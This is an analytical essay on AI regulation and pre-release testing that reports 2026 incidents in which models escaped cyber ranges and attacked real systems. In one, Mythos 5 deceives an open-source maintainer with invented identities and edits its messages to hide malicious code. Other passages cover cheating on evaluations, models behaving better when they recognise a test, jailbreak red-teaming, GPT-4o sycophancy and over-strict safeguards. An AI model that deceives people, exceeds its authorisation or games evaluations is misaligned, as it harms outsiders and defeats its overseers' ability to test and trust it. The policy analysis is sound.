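Much of the cost of complying with a rule is about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose the tests, lawyers and paperwork for one model cost $5 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 10 percent. Thierer (2025) made this point to a House subcommittee that September, borrowing the phrase "paperwork favors the powerful". The large company can also survive a delay that would ruin the small one.

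Another worry is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies bend the regulator to their own interests, for example by getting it to keep competitors out. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark that Chilson and Thierer quote.

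Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, answered Sacks's comparison with the office that licenses American drivers by observing that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation kills industries, but it doesn't address the charge of regulatory capture, since critics of capture predict that a few old companies will thrive because new ones can't enter.

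Exempting small companies is a better answer. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would reserve its most demanding outside assessment for developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. AI companies that don't build frontier models would have no duties under the bill. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller companies too, though this is less of a problem for thresholds set in dollars than for those set in computation.

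A company's motive for requesting a rule is a poor guide to the rule's merit, because a rule requested to hurt rivals may still prevent deaths. Chilson and Thierer think it plausible that the June export controls advanced Anthropic's strategy by setting a precedent for licensing. But if both asking for regulation and being hurt by it count as signs of capture, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

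The June episode better fits Londoño's prediction that officials who can block a release will use this power to punish companies they dislike. The company that lost its products was one of the largest in the industry and was already in a bitter dispute with the administration.

### Rivalry with China

In testimony to Congress about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in April 2025, Thierer (2025) titled part of his statement "China Has Caught Up". In written testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Chilson (2026) cited a New York Times report from the same month that Chinese models were closing the gap with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both want Congress to conclude that American companies should not have to wait for permission while their Chinese rivals carry on.

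How far a pre-release check sets a company back depends on what the company can do while it waits. If an American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and each release requires a two-month check, the public gets each American model four months before the Chinese equivalent instead of six. If research continues during the check, the delays don't accumulate, so the tenth model is two months late rather than twenty.

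Delays could add up if the company needs income from one model to pay for the next. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A delay that applied equally to every competitor would mostly postpone this period, but one that applied only to American companies would shorten it. Ball's point is therefore a strong objection to a long review and a weaker one to a short review.

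A more difficult objection to checks is that a foreign company may publish an equally dangerous model. An American check would then only delay the danger. Ball estimates that a costly capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so the delay may be short, but it may still be long enough for software companies to repair the flaws that the model can find.

The rivalry argument is weaker when the danger is to Americans themselves. If an American model helps someone start an epidemic in Chicago, having released it before the Chinese one does not reduce the harm. Publishing a model's weights also gives them to Chinese companies, so a government that cared only about the race might want more control over some releases. China narrowed the gap while American companies faced few federal requirements before release, so light rules were evidently not enough to preserve the lead,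 although heavier ones might have lost it sooner.

### The internet of the 1990s

The main historical example of permissionless innovation is the American internet. Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that bipartisan decisions in the 1990s let digital technology be "born free". He cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a Clinton administration policy that promoted a national framework for electronic commerce. Nobody needed a licence to open a website. Thierer credits this approach with American leadership in almost every part of computing and digital commerce, and blames heavier regulation for Europe's weakness.

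Some of the credit is surely deserved. When an online shop failed in 1999, its investors lost money and other people tried again with a better idea, much as Wildavsky would have hoped. But the United States led the world in software and microprocessors before Congress passed any of these laws. Europe also had many languages, separate national markets and less venture capital. A comparison between two continents can't show how much of the difference came from regulation.

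Critics point to the harms of social media, which companies and governments were slow to repair. Facebook, which opened in 2004, admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was safe enough for children. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage depression social media has caused. By the time people began to suspect these harms, billions were using the services and industries depended on them.

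These failures don't show that approval would have worked. An official reviewing Facebook in 2004, when it was a directory for college students, would hardly have predicted what later versions would do to 13-year-olds. Thierer is also right that some fears about the internet were exaggerated, and gives the panic over "stranger danger" as an example. Regular monitoring after release, with the power to demand changes, would probably have done more good than a licence at the start.

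The precedent is also a poor test of releasing first and paying for harm later, because for much of the harm that critics complain about, the law required neither a check beforehand nor payment afterwards. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which gave websites broad protection from liability for what their users post. Thierer's 2016 book likewise recommends protecting online intermediaries from "punishing liability".

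### The conditions for trial and error

Trial and error works when the errors are small, visible, traceable and correctable. People can try again after a small error, and the other three conditions let them learn from it and act on the lesson. Short quotes Wildavsky's own statement that people must sample the unknown "in small doses", and adds that having many separate parts protects a system only if the parts fail independently. This matters for AI because millions of people may use the same model, so one fault appears everywhere at once.

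Suppose an airline's chatbot tells customers that they can claim a refund after their flight, when they must claim it before. A customer applies, the airline refuses, and he sends a screenshot of the conversation. The airline searches its records and finds 400 customers who got the same advice and lost an average of $300 each. It pays them $120,000 in total, corrects the chatbot and adds the question to its tests. The first customer who applied discovered the error, and the airline could trace it to the chatbot from its records. Other airlines can read about the case and check their own chatbots. An approval process might have caught the mistake, but it would have delayed a useful service to prevent a loss that the airline could easily repay.

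Now suppose that a model helps someone with little training to make a dangerous pathogen. The first error may kill thousands of people. Nobody notices it until people fall ill, perhaps weeks after the pathogen's release. Investigators may identify the pathogen without learning that an AI model helped to make it. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no company has a record of the conversation. The developer can strengthen its safeguards afterwards, which might stop the next attacker but can't undo the harm already done.

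Years without an attack would also be weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year, there is still about a 90 percent chance that none will happen in five years.

Trial and error still has a place in this case, because too much caution is much easier to survive than too little. Ball reports that users generally found Fable's safeguards far too strict, and that people who asked about biology were often moved to an older model. These users notice the problem at once and complain, and the company can loosen the safeguard a little at a time. Starting with no safeguard and tightening it after an epidemic would not be safe.

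### The exceptions that defenders allow

Writers in this tradition have mostly accepted that some dangers call for action in advance. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and leaving the rest to resilience. Because he wrote "or", his proposal covers a catastrophe that is very dangerous but unlikely.

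More's test is narrower, since he would consider a restriction only where the probability and severity of a harm are both significant. He prioritizes irreversible harms over temporary ones, but also immediate threats over distant ones and more certain threats over less certain ones.

Thierer supports what he calls an "anti-catastrophe principle" and gives bans on private possession of uranium and bazookas as obvious examples. He lists five features of a harm that might justify precaution, some of which apply to help with a biological weapon.

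| Feature on Thierer's list | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Unknown, and perhaps unlikely for any one model |
| Tangible | Yes |
| Immediate | Unclear |
| Irreversible | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Yes, at worst |

If a harm must meet all five criteria, the exception doesn't cover catastrophes of low or unknown probability, which concern Sunstein most. When a harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, even a 1 percent chance of it is too high to justify release, but a rule that blocked release only when the harm was "highly probable" would allow a model with a 20 percent chance of causing it.

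Thierer is less strict elsewhere. When he describes the principle in his text, he requires the harm to be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but does not mention high probability. He also wants a benefit-cost analysis in each case, which can justify guarding against an unlikely harm if it is large enough. This brings him fairly close to Sunstein when officials can estimate the probability.

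When nobody can estimate the probabilities of harm, Sunstein would sometimes give extra weight to the worst case, while Thierer would leave the burden of proof on the regulator. Wildavsky objected to any extra weight because an assessment already accounts for how bad each outcome would be, so "risk aversion is already contained in risk assessment". He was right to warn against counting the same danger twice, but his argument assumes that the assessor has some probabilities to work with. Seth Baum's *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* uses AI as an example of a threat for which reducing the probability may work better than increasing resilience.

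The gap has narrowed further on frontier models. Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that CAISI and its parent agency should oversee the safety and security of these models, and that lawmakers could give them more authority and money to do so. Ball's 2025 framework includes government testing for national security risks before deployment. In June 2026 Chilson and Thierer called for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", and in July Londoño asked Congress for clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

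They still resist a general power to withhold permission. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed voluntary testing before deployment, using powers that federal agencies already have. A voluntary scheme gives the government information about a dangerous model if the company takes part. It does little about a company that refuses or releases its model despite a bad result.

### How an exception can grow

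Defenders of permissionless innovation worry that an exception for catastrophic risks could expand to cover everything. Thierer noted in 2016 that philosophers can connect any argument about technology to the future of humanity. The worry is reasonable for general-purpose models, because the same model that might help someone make a pathogen also reads scans and writes letters. Restricting uranium doesn't delay the sale of copper, but checking a model for one danger before release delays all its harmless uses.

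The limits of the exception are also vague. Thierer conceded in a 2017 Technology Liberation Front blog post, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, that the bounds of permissionless innovation are hard to define, just as the precautionary principle fails to specify when precautions should apply. Vague limits let officials change their minds quickly. The White House order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a special licence to distribute two of its models.

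Congress could make an exception harder to stretch by naming the harms it covers, limiting how long a check may last and requiring officials to give written reasons that a court can review. More's principle includes another useful safeguard, a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit a restriction once conditions may have changed.

An exception can also be so narrow that it covers nothing. If officials are allowed to act only against a harm that is both highly probable and immediate, they may have to wait for evidence that only a successful attack could provide.

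## What tests before release can and cannot show

Companies and governments test models before release to learn what they can do before attackers find out. These tests are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous but much worse at showing that it won't. In 2026, several tests also ended with a model breaking into the systems of people who weren't involved.

### How an assessment works

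Tests before release measure only the harms that a developer chooses to look for. Developers report these tests in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, also covers more everyday faults, such as invented facts and deceiving users.

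The developer then decides how much ability is too much. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave plenty of room for judgement. Some weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" this level, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

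To see whether a model crosses a threshold, testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They switch off the filters that block harmful requests, give the model software tools and let it work for a long time. Weak elicitation would make the model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has shown that raising the limit on computation alone changes how capable a model appears.

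The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty may be a poor guide to which tasks a model can solve. That would make it hard to base a threshold on task difficulty.

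The next step is red-teaming, in which people or software attack the model's safeguards to try to make it do harm, for example with jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with fixed sets of jailbreaks and with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. A safeguard that survives such attacks has been tested only against methods known at the time. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

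Outsiders may then repeat some of the work. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several versions of the same model with different safeguards. Such a model is protected both by its training to refuse harmful requests and by separate filters that check what goes in and out. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, though earlier models had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw might never have reached the public. But without the outside test, protection against these requests would have depended almost entirely on the filters.

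Finally, someone decides whether to release the model. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that the company was releasing the model, its first at the Critical level, with much stronger protection against harmful cyber activity. A selected group got the most advanced cyber abilities first. The tests changed what the public received, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the results and decided that its own remedy was good enough.

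### The Zero Energy test

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of what testers can establish about ability. In April 2026 AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) modelled on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the main difference was that the builders had not deliberately planted any route in, so a model had to find a weakness they did not know about.

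Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

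The conditions favoured the attacker, however. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within fifteen hours. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. So the results don't show that a member of the public can use the model to break into a company's network, and they don't measure how well the safeguards work.

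They do show that nobody can defend the public release by arguing that the model lacks the ability. At $168 a run, cost is hardly an obstacle either. The defence has to rest on the safeguards, and therefore on tests of the safeguards, as well as on the security of the weights.

This result alone would give a regulator deciding about a release in November reason to demand evidence about safeguards and security, but not enough reason to forbid the release. It would be a much stronger argument against publishing the weights. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Defenders may therefore have only a few months to prepare, whatever any one company does with its own model.

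### What a clean record proves

A dozen runs were enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, but it takes far more runs to show that a model almost never does something harmful.

Let *p* be the probability of harm in a single trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians ask which value of *p* would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

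(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures. The calculation for a drug trial with 3,000 patients used the same rule.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 trials without any harm. The upper bound on the harm rate, at 95% confidence, is then 3/100,000, or 30 harms per million uses. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still cause up to 3,000 harms a day. To lower the bound to one harm per million uses, the company would need three million trials without harm.

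The bound is only an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. Testers can lower the bound substantially by concentrating on dangerous requests instead of sampling ordinary conversations at random. If all 100,000 trials were attempts to get help with a weapon, and only one real request in 10,000 is of that kind, the bound falls to three harms per billion uses.

The bound is less useful against attackers, because someone who finds a jailbreak uses it again and may share it with others. If one in 100,000 attempts succeeds during testing, the method behind it may succeed nearly every time after people learn it, so the average from the test is a poor measure of the danger.

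### Why tests differ from real use

The arithmetic also holds only if the test resembles actual use. Customers bring their own files, connect the model to other software and keep it working for hours on tasks that testers didn't anticipate. OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap for GPT-6 Astra. It used its staff's traffic with Codex, its coding tool, to simulate deployment and forecast how the model would misbehave. Real work provides better test cases than invented puzzles, but the programmers at an AI company aren't very representative of the public.

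Cheating distorts results too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer through a gap in the test, its score may reflect the gap more than the skill the testers wanted to measure. The tests also keep changing. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI noted in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions.

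Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and taking steps to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

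There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it did not. Clean results from such models may therefore show only that they behave well when they think they are being tested.

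Testers can look for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a substantial decline in how well monitors can use this reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

A model may also mistake the real world for a test and do things there that it would otherwise avoid. Several models seem to have done something like this in 2026.

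### When a test reaches outsiders

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. It had switched off the safety filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that models took against real people or organisations during 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

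In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that vigilant people prevented it where no technical barrier existed.

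Nobody had told the model whether it could deceive people, and a faulty prompt in some runs made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. By AISI's count, the 17 actions came from 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five. That fraction is a poor guide to the true rate, because the model left accounts and instructions online that later runs found and used. The trials therefore lacked the independence that the 3/*n* rule requires.

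In an assessment of four incidents, Anthropic reported similar trouble in its own testing, where four of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber exercises built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
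- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January 2026 after it had been unable to abort its task.

Other companies' models also escaped their test environments. CyberScoop reported that on 29 July, the day after AISI's discovery, OpenAI models reached the internet through another configuration error during a test that Irregular ran, and exploited a real website. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the break-ins used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

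Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. It later reconsidered how much that excused. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), similarly found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

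These cases have limits as evidence. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, and it calculated that the cyber filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. It also concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The audits may have missed it partly because it is rare. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six runs, or one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a system. At that rate, a tester who ran 10,000 exercises would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no break-ins.

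### Why release is a late place to start

A rule that applied only from public release would have covered none of these tests. It could even make such incidents more common, because a company trying to satisfy a demanding regulator would run its most capable models more often with the safeguards off and under instructions to attack something.

Tests before release can also come too late to prevent harm from a model's internal use. A model that writes code for its developer may have broad access to computers and no paying customers to report problems. Anthropic's research model, which was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outside accounts during internal use. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm may come from people who misuse public models and also from agents that exceed their authorisation in research or other privileged settings. OpenAI now includes a section on internal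 deployment in its system cards, but it publishes the cards at release, when internal use has been under way for some time.

A law could attach duties to the first risky use instead. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs must contain them whether or not they sell a vaccine, and AI developers could be required to contain powerful models in much the same way. The measures are fairly ordinary. AISI is now restricting internet access in its cyber ranges, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic believes that isolating its test environments as intended would have prevented its incidents. These measures don't require a regulator to predict a model's effects on society, and they wouldn't delay a launch by much.

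Supporters of permissionless innovation can fairly cite the summer's incidents as an example of learning by trial and error. The damage was limited, investigators could trace it, and the testers changed their methods. But GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for more than three weeks when AISI published a new evaluation of it on 28 September. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

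### Independence, access and time

Most outside testing depends on the developer's cooperation. The developer decides which version the testers get, for how long and with which safeguards off. Testers may worry that a developer they annoy won't invite them back. Their findings can still be true, and SecureBio, for example, reported a weakness that the developer then fixed. But readers cannot learn from a published test about the tests that a developer turned down.

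Testers also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. AISI tested its copy from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost 43 hours to solve Zero Energy, so a few days leaves little room to run a long task, study the result and try again. Speed also affects judgement. Anthropic said its first account of its incidents was milder partly because it wanted to disclose them quickly.

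Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, much broader access to investigate those incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period in question, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. Outside testers usually get far less access before a release, but Anthropic agreed to this only after the incidents had happened.

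In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and whether employees may speak to evaluators became a public dispute. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

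Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has good reasons to control some information, such as details that would help a thief steal the weights. But evaluators need insiders to tell them where to look, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. Written permission like that Anthropic gave its staff for the METR investigation would remove much of that doubt. The 30-day federal access window and licensed auditors in American policy proposals address the problems of time and independence.

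### What an imperfect test is worth

Chilson's warning that approval creates "a false sense of security" is somewhat persuasive after this year's events, but a test can be worth running even if it doesn't catch everything.

Suppose that one new model in ten has a catastrophic flaw, and that testing catches 70 percent of the flawed models without failing any sound ones. Of 100 models, 90 sound ones and 3 flawed ones would pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10 percent to about 3 percent. Suppose also that a regulator should approve a product when the chance of harm is below *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit and *H* is the possible harm. An untested model would then be acceptable only if the possible harm was less than 9 times the benefit. For a model that had passed, the limit would be 30 times. If the harm was 99 times the benefit, a pass would not be enough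 unless the tests caught about 91 percent of flawed models.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate the source of the disagreement. An imperfect test can justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too risky, and a failed test can stop a release. But testing doesn't help much if the flaws testers miss are also the worst ones.

There is reason for optimism about testing for dangerous abilities, because testers are most likely to find the ones that would give an attacker reliable help. If a model can break into a hardened network most of the time, testers will see this within a few runs, provided they try hard enough to draw the ability out. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has less than a 3 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. OpenAI found such an ability in GPT-6 Astra before its public release and added protection.

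Dangerous behaviour is harder to catch. A model that attacks strangers once in 20,000 runs can easily pass a test, though more runs would help to catch it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may pass however many times it is run.

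## What release to the public has revealed

Makers of frontier models readily admit that their tests miss faults. Companies that practise iterative deployment argue that public use will reveal these faults and that each release will help make the next one safer. Several failures since 2025 show how well this works. Driverless cars provide a longer record, with much better data, of testing a product among people who never chose to take part.

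### Why companies release in order to learn

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from March 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. The company used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the intellectual work a person can. If progress comes in a jump, a developer gets little practice with anything like the real danger, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says this is why it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner.

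*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview with Altman. He expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and thought that later systems might carry risks that are hard to imagine. But he believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

Before the public had GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found a weakness in it that OpenAI then repaired. The claim that only public use reveals a model's weaknesses therefore goes too far. The more modest claim that use reveals things tests don't is much easier to defend.

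Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought its statement pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps during 2019, starting with the smallest version, so it was already combining caution with learning from use.

The argument also depends on progress being gradual. By some measures it is, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest cyber range, and its successor solved it every time. OpenAI would have learned little from the older model about what the public might do with that ability. The company accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and says it might limit those models to trusted users.

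Even if release is the best teacher, it may not take many users to learn the lesson. Guerreiro and colleagues built an economic model of this problem. Let *μ* be the number of people who get the AI system and *κ* the number at which the developer is certain to learn how harmful it is. For smaller releases, the chance of learning is

*π*(*μ*) = (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, with *α* less than 1.

Harm to outsiders grows in proportion to *μ*, but the chance of learning rises fastest when *μ* is small. If *α* is one half, a release to 1 percent of *κ* gives a 10 percent chance of learning with 1 percent of the harm, and a release to 25 percent gives a 50 percent chance. Nobody knows *α* for a real model, and it must vary with the fault. A few hundred users can discover that a chatbot is rude, but it takes far more users to discover a fault that affects one person in a million.

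Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and don't bear the harm to outsiders, so developers left to themselves won't choose the right amount of testing. In their model, the best policy is for a regulator to decide whether a system can be released to everyone at once or needs a limited trial first. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system more widely or withdraw it. They also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that the value of learning can justify faster adoption, as long as people can reverse it.

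### From fault to repair

Several things have to go right before a release makes anyone safer:

1. People use the model in a way that brings out the fault. A fault that appears only after months of daily conversation won't show up in the first week.
2. Someone notices the harm and reports it. Users complain about rudeness sooner than about flattery, and a victim who doesn't know that a model was involved can't report it.
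3. Engineers find the cause, which is harder if the company changed several things at once or has no record of the conversations.
4. The company repairs the fault without creating another.
5. If the repair takes time, the company withdraws or restricts the model in the meantime. It can't do this with published weights, and customers who depend on the model may object.

Wildavsky's conditions for trial and error hold only if all of this happens before the harm becomes large.

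Detection depends heavily on what users can see. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents, mostly from places where programmers gather. Nobody has verified them. An automated classifier rated 79 percent of the incidents negligible or minor and 121, about 3 percent, severe. Overeager agents account for 43 percent of the complaints, while only 15 complaints concern hidden backdoors. That low number is weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because programmers can't report backdoors they haven't found.

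### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

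OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, general behaviour and safety, and experienced employees had chatted with the model to see how it felt. A small number of users then received it in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different people and compares the results. The automated scores looked good and the users liked the model, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some of the employees said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the automated scores and the A/B results and launched the update.

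OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes that had looked harmless individually had together done the damage. One of them rewarded the model during training for getting a thumbs-up from users. This probably made the model more agreeable, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. The A/B test had the same weakness because it relied on the preferences of the users being flattered, so a larger test of this kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

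The update reached everyone on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days, but 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many were exposed. Nobody has counted how many the update harmed. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, and families have since sued AI companies over chatbots and self-harm.

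The rollback worked, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The episode supports the case for iterative deployment, because millions of users exposed a gap in the tests within days. However, OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A test that needed fairly few resources could have caught the fault if someone had made it a condition of launch.

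A later attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was harder. The model had been available for only 15 months when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

### Grok's failures

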